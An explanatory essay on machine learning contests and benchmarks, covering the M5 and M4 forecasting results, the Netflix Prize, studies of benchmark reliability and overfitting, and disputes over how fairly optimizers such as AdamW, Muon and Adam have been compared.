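The 22.4% improvement came mostly from forecasts of sales totals. Among the top 50 teams, the average improvement over exponential smoothing was 40% for Walmart's total sales but only about 3% for individual products, whether their sales were counted across all stores, by state or by store. A store manager deciding how many units of one product to order would therefore see a much smaller improvement than 22.4%.

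The scoring rule contributed to this. It weighted the 12 levels of detail equally, so the 30,490 series for single products in single stores together made up only a twelfth of the score. Within each level, products with higher sales revenue counted for more. When the organizers instead ranked the methods on every series equally, the teams in 8th, 10th and 11th place did significantly better than the winner. The official score was reasonable for a retailer that cares most about its expensive and fast-selling products, but another reasonable score would have produced a different winner.

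Makridakis and colleagues argue that small gains in accuracy can allow considerable reductions in stock. Lokad, a supply chain software company that competed in M5, says that in its experience a 5% improvement in a score for forecasts of uncertainty would make almost no noticeable financial difference, even for a retailer of Walmart's size. It considers other problems more important, such as empty shelves, changing product ranges and unreliable delivery times, though it has an interest in this view because it sells software for such problems. Neither argument is based on a measurement of what Walmart would have saved, and the contest did not provide one.

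### Neural forecasting in 2026

Neural networks have since become much better at forecasting. Developers now train a large network on many thousands of series from different fields, then apply it to a new series without further training, an approach called zero-shot forecasting. Like Smyl's network, these models learn patterns across many series.

GIFT-Eval, a common forecasting benchmark, has 55 datasets and 97 test cases, according to *Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026). *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) lists results on this benchmark in which all three pretrained models had lower errors than every statistical method and every separately trained neural network.

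*When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) compares pretrained models with older methods on 30 datasets. The average scaled error was 0.88 for the best pretrained model and 1.64 for ARIMA, a standard statistical method. These averages exaggerate the typical gap because a few datasets with very large errors dominate them. Gradient-boosted trees, the method that won M5, averaged 2.43. In this study they used only past values and could not continue a trend beyond the range of their training data. On M4's hourly series, no older method beat the pretrained models.

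That last result may overstate the pretrained models' accuracy, because M4's data have been public since 2018 and the models may have trained on them. Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid this problem. *TS-ICL* (2026) uses one called TIME, whose 98 tasks are meant to exclude such leaks. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) tests models on live data, and on its ten eligible datasets the pretrained models consistently beat the statistical ones. Moirai-2.0 and TimesFM-2.5 had the best average ranks.

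Pretrained models still have weaknesses. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites benchmarks in which they did no better than carefully tuned task-specific models, and worse than statistical methods on irregular series. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a study of five pretrained models whose uncertainty estimates became less reliable the further ahead they forecast. Still, M4's result against pure machine learning is out of date. A contest tests only the methods of its year, so a field that had treated M4 as final would have missed the later improvement.

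### The Netflix Prize

Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by mail, announced its contest in October 2006. Its program Cinematch predicted how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give a film. Netflix offered $1 million to the first team to reduce the program's error by 10%. It released about 100 million ratings of 18,000 films by 480,000 customers, according to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012).

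The score was the root mean squared error,

RMSE = √( (1/N) × Σ (predicted rating − true rating)² )

over N hidden ratings. Cinematch scored 0.9525, so the target was 0.8572. Like Kaggle, Netflix used one part of the hidden data for the public ranking and another to choose the winner, and it did not say which ratings were in which half.

The winning team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, reached 0.8567 in 2009. A rival team matched its score but submitted 20 minutes later. The contest was a success by the usual standards, with a secret test set, thousands of teams and a target that took almost three years to reach.

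### What Netflix used

Amatriain and Basilico (2012) report in *Netflix Recommendations* that, at the end of the first year, Netflix paid a smaller prize to a team that had combined 107 algorithms after more than 2,000 hours of work. The company's engineers examined the two best components and put both into use.

One was matrix factorization, which describes each customer and each film with a short list of numbers. In its basic form, it predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the first number in the customer's list measures how much they like comedies, and the first number in the film's list measures how comic it is, high values in both raise the prediction. The program learns these numbers from the ratings, so nobody has to label the films.

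The other was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network with one layer for the customer's ratings and one hidden layer. Hinton's group in Toronto had adapted it to film ratings and also used such networks to pretrain its early speech recognizers. The contest therefore brought a neural network into Netflix's service, although no neural network had won it alone.

| Method | Reduction in Cinematch's error |
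|---|---|
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 5.6% |
| Matrix factorization | 6.4% |
| These two combined | about 7.6% |
| First-year winner (107 algorithms) | 8.43% |
| Final winner (hundreds of models) | 10.06% |

Two components therefore provided about three-quarters of the final improvement. Even these needed work before Netflix could use them. The contestants had built them for 100 million ratings, but Netflix had more than 5 billion, and the original versions could not adapt when customers added new ratings.

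Netflix tested some of the final winner's new methods and decided that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort. The contest's rules had given teams no reason to consider that effort. A team improved its chances by adding any model that lowered its blend's error, but Netflix would have had to run and maintain every model. Amatriain adds in *Big & Personal* (2013) that people rate films inconsistently, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. The prize target was fairly close to this limit, so the last small gains were especially hard to achieve.

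This is a problem for Dahl and colleagues' argument, which depends on practitioners adopting the winners. Netflix had designed the test itself, so it had no reason to doubt the winner's accuracy. A faster training algorithm could likewise win fairly and still go unused if it is too difficult to build into existing software.

### A goal that moved

Netflix's business had also changed during the contest. It introduced streaming in 2007, and by 2012 it could see what people played and whether they finished it. Streaming customers could try several videos in one evening instead of choosing a DVD days ahead. The important task became choosing which titles to show on the home page and in what order. Predicted ratings were only one input, along with popularity, variety and how new a title was. Amatriain and Basilico call the rating error a "proxy question" that was easier to measure than the quality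 of recommendations.

Deep learning eventually improved Netflix's recommendations, but through the company's own experiments. *Deep learning for recommender systems* (2021), by Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues at Netflix, reports that deep networks at first did not significantly outperform simpler, well-tuned methods. The restricted Boltzmann machine was unstable in training and hard to adapt to tasks other than predicting ratings. Deep networks outperformed the simpler methods only when the researchers added other kinds of information. In one model, using the exact time of each viewing instead of time categories improved the ranking score by more than 30 percentage points.

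Even large gains on past data sometimes disappeared when Netflix tested the new recommendations on customers, and in rare cases the results got worse. Steck and colleagues explain that a more powerful model can fit a short-term measure, such as clicks, so closely that it moves away from the real aim of long-term satisfaction. They had to improve their measures as well as their models, through repeated trials with customers. The Netflix Prize could not have improved its measure this way, because its organizers had to commit to one in 2006.

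## Why contest results persuaded outsiders, and how far they can be trusted

Vision researchers adopted AlexNet's method within about two years of its win, but Netflix never used the entry that won its million-dollar prize. Several authors have tried to explain why contest scores can convince people who would ignore a paper. Some stress that a score can end a dispute, others that outsiders can understand it or that rivals can repeat the result. To test whether the scores deserve this trust, researchers have scored old methods on new data.

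### Agreement without a theory

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, distinguish organic from formal evaluation of scientific work. In organic evaluation, researchers weigh many qualities of a claim, such as accuracy, simplicity and explanatory value, and agreement forms over years as others build on the work or ignore it. In formal evaluation, a central body chooses one or a few qualities, measures them and announces the result immediately.

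In their account, organic evaluation failed in early AI research because the leading groups disagreed about what intelligence was and what a good theory of it would look like, and because they tested their programs on puzzles too small to settle anything. DARPA's program managers often lacked the expertise to assess the projects they paid for, and judged them partly by how confident a speaker seemed and how the other grant holders in the room reacted.

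The first speech recognition contest, in 1987, had two entrants. Carnegie Mellon University entered a program built on hand-written rules. The company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which learns from recordings how likely different sequences of sounds and words are. BBN's program won narrowly, which could have been a fluke, but five more teams entered the next year and the statistical model won decisively. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entry and so had a stake in the story. Everyone knew that counting correct words was a crude measure, but it let people see which program worked better without first agreeing on a theory of language.

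Koch and Peterson think the same mechanism later narrowed the field. Once researchers needed a record score to publish in the top venues, the safest choice was to improve the leading method slightly. Other strengths became harder to show. For example, machine learning papers had once plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so readers could see which methods needed little data, but tables of final accuracy largely replaced these plots.

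Koch and Peterson's main quantitative evidence comes from 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018. The number of papers on neural networks rose steeply from 2013, while the number on rival methods stayed about level, so their share shrank. These counts show that the field narrowed but cannot show that benchmarks caused the narrowing, which Koch and Peterson also attribute to the growing importance of data, processors and company money. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers the same history, describes a loop in which benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and the networks were so opaque that researchers had little except benchmarks to judge them by.

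Some supporters of contests accept part of this criticism. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025) want to extend contests to science and engineering but concede that a new idea can hardly compete right away with a method that others have developed for two decades. A contest may therefore reject a promising method just because it is new.

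### A number that outsiders can read

Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, compare a benchmark dataset to a basketball court. Because every court has the same lines, people can compare a win in Toronto with one in New Orleans. In their account, Highleyman's handwritten characters gave researchers shared data, DARPA then made evaluations standard, and the Netflix Prize later turned them into a public competition.

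The first stage showed why a shared test is useful. Bledsoe and a colleague had reported that their method recognized 78.4% of hand-printed characters. When Highleyman and Kamentsky tried it on their own data, it recognized 19.6%. Their characters may have been harder, so the gap does not prove the first figure wrong. But someone who had read only the original paper would have had no reason to doubt the 78.4% figure.

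DARPA's scores also reached funders who could not judge the methods. Some laboratories joined the evaluations even though DARPA was not paying them.

People who rely on a simple score can easily forget its limits. Highleyman offered his data as an "incomplete" and "temporary standard", and wrote that a formal one would need more thought. Orr and Kang argue that such warnings tend to disappear as a dataset spreads, because each new paper has to use the same data as earlier papers for its results to be comparable. The dataset gains authority from use, whether or not anyone has checked that it suits the purpose.

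### Shared data and shared code

In Hardt and Recht's view, the dataset makes the system work. They describe machine learning as organized trial and error: "Anything goes as far as training is concerned", within the limits of the available computing, if the program then does well on the test data. Researchers can show skeptics that a method works without having to explain why. The dataset also defines the problem, so academic and company researchers work on the same one.

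Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, credits the fast progress of machine learning to a combination of three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can run, and holding challenges with a common score. A researcher can then repeat another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something and publish the new version. Donoho calls this "frictionless reproducibility" and says progress is notably slower in fields with only two of the three.

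Donoho also thinks that neural networks became dominant partly by chance. In earlier challenges, older methods had brought face, fingerprint and voice recognition from poor results to human level. Researchers have since found other designs that are easier to explain, need less computing power and could have matched AlexNet's improvement. If somebody had entered one in 2012, Donoho suggests, funding and researchers might have gone to that design instead. Koch and Peterson disagree because they believe that only neural networks could make full use of the new data and processors. Neither view can be tested, but a contest ranks only the methods that people enter, so a win doesn't show that no better method exists.

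Donoho's point about code fits the earlier cases fairly well. Krizhevsky's code let other groups check AlexNet within a year, and most biologists could use AlphaFold 2 only after DeepMind released it. Speech recognition is a partial exception, because graduate students brought the method from Toronto to the companies in person. Donoho's account explains how a method spreads once people want to try it, but it explains less about why they want to. The hidden answers and the familiar test help explain that.

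### Do the rankings hold on new data?

A test set is trustworthy if contestants use it once, but researchers have evaluated programs on popular ones tens of thousands of times. Hardt and Recht work out how much damage this could do. Suppose that a test has n examples and that researchers score k programs on it. If they chose all the programs in advance, the largest error in the measured scores is roughly

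√( log k / n )

If they can choose each program after seeing the earlier scores, the error can grow to roughly

√( k / n )

For 1,000 programs and 10,000 examples, ignoring constant factors, the first formula gives about 0.03 and the second about 0.32. On a test with two possible answers, a cheating contestant could produce an error of the size the second formula gives by submitting many programs that guess at random, keeping those that happened to score above 50%, and combining their answers by majority vote. The combined program would score well above 50% on the test but no better than chance on other examples.

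If real researchers had done similar damage by accident, old benchmark results would be worthless. Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this in 2019 by collecting new test pictures for ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka's summary, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the programs held, and the newer, more accurate programs lost less. Overfitting to the old test should have produced the opposite pattern, since the designers of newer programs had more years of published scores to learn from. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to small differences in how they had collected the pictures.

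Kaggle's contests allow a similar check because Kaggle keeps a second secret test set for the final ranking. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the two sets of scores in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019). *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that benchmarks in general worked even though they shouldn't have.

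Hardt and Recht offer two partial explanations. Programs tend to make mistakes on the same difficult examples, so the answers of a thousand programs vary much less than they would in the worst case. Researchers also mostly publish only clear improvements on the best earlier score, so small accidental gains rarely influence what others try next.

An organizer can enforce the second habit with a procedure called the Ladder. The server announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The error in the best announced score is at most roughly the cube root of log(kn)/n. In the example above, this bound is about 0.12, and it hardly changes if the number of submissions grows tenfold.

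Hidden answers also protect against researchers retraining a network from different random starting weights and publishing only the run that tests best. Kutz and colleagues trained the same small network 1,000 times to fit a noisy curve between x = 20 and x = 40, then tested it between 0 and 50. The runs all fitted the training points about equally well, but their error on the wider range varied from about 29 to 185, with an average of 67. A researcher who published only the best run would report less than half the average error. This test was unusually hard, because the network had to predict far outside the range it had trained on. Even with hidden answers, the organizers of a contest that scores training procedures need several runs of each entry to tell a better method from a lucky start.

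### When the choice of tasks decides the winner

Recht and colleagues tested models on new pictures for the same task. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) examined how the choice of tasks affects rankings. It took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of English comprehension, and ranked the models on each of the 70 possible selections of four tests. Across these selections, six different models came first, and the top three places were filled in almost 60 different ways.

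The choice of tests can change which model wins. Suppose model A scores 90, 90, 60 and 60 on four tests and model B scores 76 on each. B wins with an average of 76 to A's 75. If the organizers drop the last test, A wins by 80 to 76, although neither model has changed. Ranking by average also favors models that do fairly well on every test, while a user with one particular task may be better off with a specialist.

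An average also gives a point on one task the same weight as a point on another. Raji and colleagues quote Wagstaff's objection that 80% accuracy might be enough for sorting irises, but a person who wants to eat a wild mushroom needs at least 99%.

The SuperGLUE result does not contradict the ImageNet result. Recht and colleagues compared programs from several years of rapid progress on a nearly identical task. Many of the SuperGLUE models were variations on one design, and each selection of tests measured a somewhat different mixture of skills. Rankings are reliable when the methods differ a lot and the task stays the same, but much less reliable when several good methods score similarly and the organizers must choose which tasks to average. A contest for general-purpose training algorithms is closer to the second situation, and optimizer rankings are also sensitive to tuning.

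### Claims that are broader than the test

Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks can measure progress on a specific, practical task, but object to treating one as a measure of a general ability such as "vision" or "language understanding". Li described ImageNet as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, but 45% of the pictures in its 2011 version came from the United States and about 1% from China. GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE, was presented as a test of general language understanding. Its creators chose its tests, all in English, from 30 proposals by colleagues, partly on the basis of licensing and file format. In 2021 Microsoft nevertheless described a model's above-human score on SuperGLUE as an "important milestone toward general AI".

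The claim that programs overtook people on ImageNet in 2015 has a similar weakness. Hardt and Recht trace the human error rate of 5.1% to a single person, who practiced on 500 pictures and then labeled 1,500. A second person, who had practiced less, had an error rate of 12%. A later and more careful study found that models did not match the best human labeler until 2020. On the 590 object categories, that person had an error rate below 1% and beat every model. Much of the apparent human weakness came from difficulty telling dog breeds apart.

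Generative AI makes broad claims even harder to test. Orr and Kang point out that a request for a picture or a story has no single right answer. Sculley, Keating and Risdal (2025), who work at Kaggle, argue that the form of benchmarking that served machine learning for decades does not work for generative models. Training-speed contests largely avoid this problem because the organizers can set a numerical target and measure how long each entry takes to reach it.

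### What a ranking can support

Freiesleben and Zezulka turn these objections into a scheme adapted from the theory of psychological testing. They distinguish five conclusions that people draw from a benchmark score and list what must be true for each to be justified.

| Inference | Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model will do as well on new examples from the same source | Enough test examples, drawn independently and not used to build the model |
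| Extrapolation | It will do as well on other benchmarks of the same kind | Similar results with related data and tasks, and scores that agree with other measures |
| Conceptualization | It is good at the task itself, such as classifying images | Data and a score that represent the task |
| Predictability | No method could do much better | Varied methods, enough data, and measurements of everything relevant |
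| Decision | People should use it for a given purpose | A rule that reflects real usefulness, is fair to different groups and has no harmful wider effects |

They find that ImageNet results are good evidence of which model is better but weak evidence of how accurate a model is. One study they cite compared 16 models on other image collections and found almost the same order as on ImageNet. In another, Salaudeen and Hardt (2026) took six methods that had raised scores on ImageNet, trained them afresh on a different collection called ImageNot, and found similar gains. This second result is more relevant to training algorithms because the researchers applied the methods again from the start, whereas Recht and colleagues had tested only finished models.

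Even rankings have limits. About 20% of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label, and the differences between models shrank when experts supplied all the suitable labels. A ranking shows only the order of the models, but a practitioner who would have to rebuild working software also needs to know the size of the gain.

The inference about predictability fails most easily. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, contestants submitted 160 entries predicting how the lives of children from more than 4,200 families had turned out by age 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for any of the outcomes that Freiesleben and Zezulka report was 0.23. Such a low score could mean that lives are unpredictable, but it could also be due to too few families or to surveys that missed something important. The weak machine learning entries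 in the M4 forecasting contest were easy to misread in a similar way.

The Netflix Prize's hidden ratings gave a sound estimate of how accurately the winning program would predict other ratings of the same kind, but they could not show whether Netflix should use the program.

### Four conditions for persuasion

The earlier cases and these studies suggest four conditions under which a contest is likely to change the practice of people who prefer another method. The conditions come partly from those cases, so the cases will fit them, and contests for training algorithms are a better check.

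1. The audience owns the test. The people who would have to change their methods set the test themselves, or already accept it as a measure of something they care about. Vision researchers could dismiss traffic signs as too easy, but not ordinary photographs.
2. The margin is large. It exceeds what luck, extra tuning or a different choice of tasks could explain. AlexNet's lead of ten points did, while the Merck winner was barely ahead of the best entry without a deep network.
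3. The answers are hidden. Contestants cannot see them before the scoring or work them out from repeated submissions. Independent repetition can partly make up for a public test, as it did in speech recognition.
4. The winner is easy to reuse. Other people can obtain it, afford to run it and fit it into their existing work. Netflix's winner did not meet this condition.

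## Why published comparisons of optimizers did not settle which is best

By 2023, researchers had invented more than a hundred training methods that were little used. They had usually compared these methods with older ones, but in terms that were hard to check. Dahl and colleagues note that papers on new network designs tend to give exact figures for accuracy or speed. Papers on optimizers made looser claims, such as that a method "frequently delivers faster convergence". To show why exact comparisons are difficult, Dahl and colleagues ran experiments in which a small, reasonable choice by the researcher changed the result.

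### When to stop the clock

Dahl and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet twice with the Adam optimizer and tracked its error on images not used for training. One run led for most of the time, but the other overtook it near the end, and the final errors were 24.0% and 24.4%. The two curves crossed several times, even when the researchers plotted only the lowest error each run had reached so far. Which run was faster therefore depends on when training counts as complete.

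AlgoPerf therefore times each method to a target error fixed in advance. But this is fair only if both methods have been tuned for speed. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW for ResNet-50 with two limits on training length, 233,333 steps and 186,666 steps. The same hyperparameters were best at both limits, and the median error over 20 runs was 22.6% at the longer limit and 22.7% at the shorter one. The shorter runs took 20% fewer steps with almost no increase in error, because the learning-rate schedule shrank to fit and most of the late improvement came sooner.

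Researchers who want the lowest possible error have little reason to look for the shortest training run that achieves it. If the inventor of a new optimizer matches their published result in fewer steps, the inventor may credit the optimizer with a speedup that AdamW could have achieved too.

### Small changes to the network

Dahl and colleagues next compared AdamW with Nesterov momentum, a version of SGD with momentum, by training a network called Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. They then changed one detail of the network, the stride in its last block. The stride is the number of positions a filter moves between readings of the image.

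| Training method | Error with stride 2 | Error with stride 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nesterov | 3.76% | 7.26% |
| AdamW | 4.07% | 4.20% |
| Nesterov with warmup | 3.80% | 3.78% |

Nesterov won on the original network but lost badly on the altered one, because the altered network's loss was much more sharply curved at the start of training. The largest curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes in the direction where it changes fastest, rose from 32 to 1,052. On a simple bowl with curvature c, plain gradient descent overshoots by more with each step if the learning rate is above 2/c. That limit would fall from about 0.06 to 0.002. Momentum changes the exact limit, but a sharply curved loss still requires small steps.

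Warmup, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps, removed the problem. With warmup, Nesterov had the lower error on both networks. The reversal in the table therefore occurred only without warmup, and it would be wrong to report it as a weakness of Nesterov in general.

Other changes had similar effects. When Dahl and colleagues added batch normalization layers to a 200-layer network, Nesterov failed to train it at every learning rate they tried, while AdamW's error rose only from 26.3% to 27.2%. Warmup did not fix the problem this time, but gradient clipping, which shortens unusually large gradients, returned Nesterov's error to its original 20.9%. On a translation network, moving the normalization layers lowered Nesterov's score by 3.0 BLEU points and AdamW's by 0.5, which widened AdamW's lead but did not change the order of the optimizers.

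Standard test problems may also favor established optimizers. People keep the network designs that train well with the optimizers they use, so Adam is likely to do well on networks developed with it.

### How much depends on tuning

A practitioner would save a lot of computation by using the same hyperparameters for every workload, meaning every training problem with its own data and model. Dahl and colleagues measured how much accuracy this would cost. Let H be a set of candidate settings, val(w, h) the error on workload w with setting h after a fixed number of steps, and val_H(w) the lowest error that any setting in H reaches on w. Then

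Φ(H) = minₕ max_w | val(w, h) − val_H(w) | / val_H(w)

For each setting, the inner part finds the workload on which that setting falls furthest behind the best setting for that workload. The minimum then picks the setting for which this largest gap is smallest. Suppose that setting A has errors of 10% and 26% on two workloads, and setting B has errors of 12% and 20%. A's largest gap is on the second workload, where its error is 30% higher than B's. B's largest gap is on the first, where its error is 20% higher than A's. Φ is therefore 0.2. It would be 0 if one setting were the best on every workload.

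Dahl and colleagues drew 100 settings for each of four optimizers and trained with every setting on eight workloads. Φ was 0.17 for NadamW (AdamW with Nesterov momentum), 0.20 for AdamW, 0.23 for Nesterov momentum and 0.24 for ordinary momentum. So even AdamW's best all-round setting was about 20% worse than necessary on at least one workload. They ran each setting only once per workload, so luck probably accounts for part of these values.

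The range of values a researcher searches also matters. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW twice, with a narrow range and with a broad one that contained it. Learning rates ran from 0.0002 to 0.005 in the narrow range and from 0.000005 to 0.02 in the broad one. The broad range was also wider for weight decay and let the momentum setting vary. With unlimited tuning, the broad range could not do worse than the narrow one. The table shows typical results after 20 tuning runs on five of the eight workloads.

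| Workload | Narrow range | Broad range |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 (error) | 23.3% | 24.3% |
| ImageNet, Vision Transformer (error) | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| Speech, Conformer (word error rate) | 7.6% | 8.1% |
| Speech, DeepSpeech (word error rate) | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| Translation, Transformer (BLEU, higher is better) | 31.4 | 31.0 |

AdamW did better with the narrow range on all eight workloads, though on some the difference was tiny. A researcher who presented the left-hand column as a new optimizer would seem to have beaten AdamW, even though both columns show AdamW. Both ranges look sensible in advance, so a researcher could unknowingly weaken a baseline by choosing the worse one. Dahl and colleagues add that the least careful experiments take the least work and tend to produce the most impressive results.

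### A dispute over adaptive optimizers

In 2017 a well-known argument began over whether practitioners should use Adam at all. Adam and AdamW are adaptive optimizers, which scale each weight's step separately. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) argued that networks trained with adaptive optimizers do worse on new data than those trained with SGD.

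They first constructed an artificial problem in which they could prove this. A program has to predict a label, +1 or −1, from a long list of numbers. The first always equals the label, and the next two are always 1. The others are useless for prediction, because each is nonzero in only one training example. Adaptive methods end up with the same positive weight, t, on each of the first three numbers. The weighted sum for a new example is therefore t + t + t = 3t if its label is +1, and −t + t + t = t if its label is −1. Both sums are positive, so the program always predicts +1. With SGD, positive and negative examples push the weights of the two constant numbers in opposite directions, which keeps them small, and the program labels every new example correctly.

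Wilson and colleagues then compared the methods on four real tasks. On CIFAR-10, SGD had an error of 7.65%, and the best adaptive method, RMSProp, had 9.60%. The gaps elsewhere were often much smaller. On one sentence-parsing test, SGD scored 91.24 and Adam 91.11. For each optimizer, they tuned the initial learning rate and how it fell during training. They left the other hyperparameters at their defaults because searching over all of them would have taken too much computation.

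Choi, Shallue and colleagues, including George Dahl, objected to those default values in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (2019). In Adam's step for each weight, η × m / (√v + ε), the constant ε is normally 0.00000001. If ε is much larger than √v, the step is close to (η/ε) × m for every weight, which is SGD with momentum at a learning rate of η/ε. Adam can therefore approximate SGD with momentum arbitrarily closely, so with enough tuning it can't do worse. The formula doesn't show whether a practitioner could find the right settings in a reasonable number of runs.

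Choi and colleagues repeated Wilson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 comparison with the original code. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, they reproduced the original result, in which Adam and RMSProp did worse than the other two optimizers. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers reached nearly the same error. Across four workloads, the best values of ε spanned ten orders of magnitude. Their best ImageNet result, an accuracy of 77.1%, came from a variant of Adam with ε set to 9,475. The best published result with comparable image processing was 76.5%, from a team that used momentum.

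The two teams' results agreed when they tuned the same way, and the reply did not show that Wilson and colleagues had measured anything wrongly. Their conclusions apply to different practitioners. Someone who tunes only the learning rate may do better with SGD on CIFAR-10, while someone who can do tens of runs will probably do at least as well with Adam. With a very large ε, though, Adam does little adaptive scaling, so good results at such settings are weak evidence that the scaling helps.

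Choi and colleagues' setup was also open to criticism. They used one batch size per workload and chose the search ranges after preliminary experiments, and they admit that the effort spent on those experiments is hard to quantify.

Dahl and colleagues list similar disputes. The inventors of RAdam, a modified Adam, reported that it outperformed Adam with warmup. Other researchers then tuned the warmup properly and found that Adam did as well or slightly better. For years, inventors of optimizers that use more detailed curvature information demonstrated them on one compression network, where simpler methods supposedly failed. In 2022 another team tuned RMSProp, one of the simpler methods, and largely closed the gap.

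### One team tunes everything

An outside team can tune all the methods if inventors cannot be relied on to tune their rivals'. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020) argued for such independent comparisons and carried one out. They tested 15 popular optimizers on eight problems, with four learning-rate schedules and four tuning budgets, which ranged from a single run with default settings to 75 runs. They trained 53,760 networks, including repeats with different random starts.

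Schmidt and colleagues found no optimizer that was clearly best. The rankings often changed from one problem to the next, and newer methods did not consistently beat Adam. Trying several optimizers with default settings worked about as well as tuning one of them. They concluded that "there are now enough optimizers" and that researchers should look for larger improvements.

An optimizer's inventor could fairly object that most of the study's networks were small and that the longest problem took about five and a half hours on a single GPU. Schmidt and colleagues also chose the search ranges themselves, based on the original papers, and an inventor might have chosen better ones. Schneider and Hennig later helped design AlgoPerf, where inventors choose their own ranges.

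By 2025 the main question was how to train large language models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi, 2025) compared 11 optimizers on models with up to 720 million parameters (weights), training 2,900 models in about 30,000 GPU hours. AdEMAMix and MARS, two relatives of AdamW, did best on the largest models.

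The ranking depended on batch size and the length of the run. With small models and small batches, a version of Muon won the shortest runs. Muon is a matrix-based optimizer, which treats each weight matrix as a whole when it scales an update. In longer runs, AdEMAMix took the lead and AdamW moved up to second. MARS did poorly with small batches but improved greatly with larger ones. Semenov and colleagues warn that a method that does well in a short speedrun (a contest to reach a fixed target as fast as possible) may not be best for the long runs that real language models need.

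### Why the claimed speedups shrank

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined claims that new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Many of the earlier papers had copied AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, which could by itself account for the largest of the claimed gains.

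Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They also varied the amount of data, from the usual guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter to eight times as much, and in a few cases sixteen times. They could not afford a full search for every combination, so they tuned in three phases:

1. On the smaller problems, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until nothing helped.
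2. On larger problems, they tuned again only those hyperparameters whose best values had shifted with the size of the model or the amount of data.
3. For the largest models, they fitted a formula to the best values found so far and used it to predict the rest. As a check, they ran a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

They measured speed in training data:

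speedup = tokens AdamW needs to reach a given loss / tokens the new optimizer needs

If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens for a result that another optimizer reaches with 10 billion, the speedup is 1.3. No optimizer achieved a speedup above about 1.4 over the well-tuned AdamW. The fastest were all matrix-based, including Muon and SOAP, but their speedup shrank as the models grew, to only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. These optimizers also take longer for each step, up to 10% longer in good implementations, which could cancel a gain of that size. The Muon model did no better than the AdamW model on ten standard language tests, averaging 67.0% compared with 67.2%.

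Muon was the best with up to four times the usual amount of training data, but SOAP and Kron, another matrix-based method, overtook it at eight times. The loss curves also crossed late in training, when the learning rate was falling, so a comparison halfway through could misidentify the best optimizer.

Some earlier comparisons were unreliable despite careful tuning. The inventors of the optimizer Sophia tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than it would otherwise have been. With properly shuffled data, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below 500 million parameters.

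### The studies come under dispute

Semenov and colleagues ranked MARS above Muon, but Wen and colleagues found the opposite. Wen's team attributes most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov's team used batches of at most about 100,000 tokens in its most thorough experiments, while Wen's team used at least 400,000. MARS averages out noise in the gradients, which helps most when batches are small. On larger models, where the batch sizes were closer, Wen's team tried higher learning rates than Semenov's team. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one of the two teams.

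Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, next challenged the shrinking speedup. They suspected that the matrix-based optimizers had fallen behind on larger models because their settings no longer suited those models. They worked out how the learning rate and weight decay should change as a network gets wider and deeper. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and an older method, Shampoo, kept a speedup of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but the advantage quickly disappeared without them. They also explain that small tuning errors matter so much because a language model's loss falls very slowly as computation increases, so a 2% difference in loss can correspond to a 40% difference in estimated computation.

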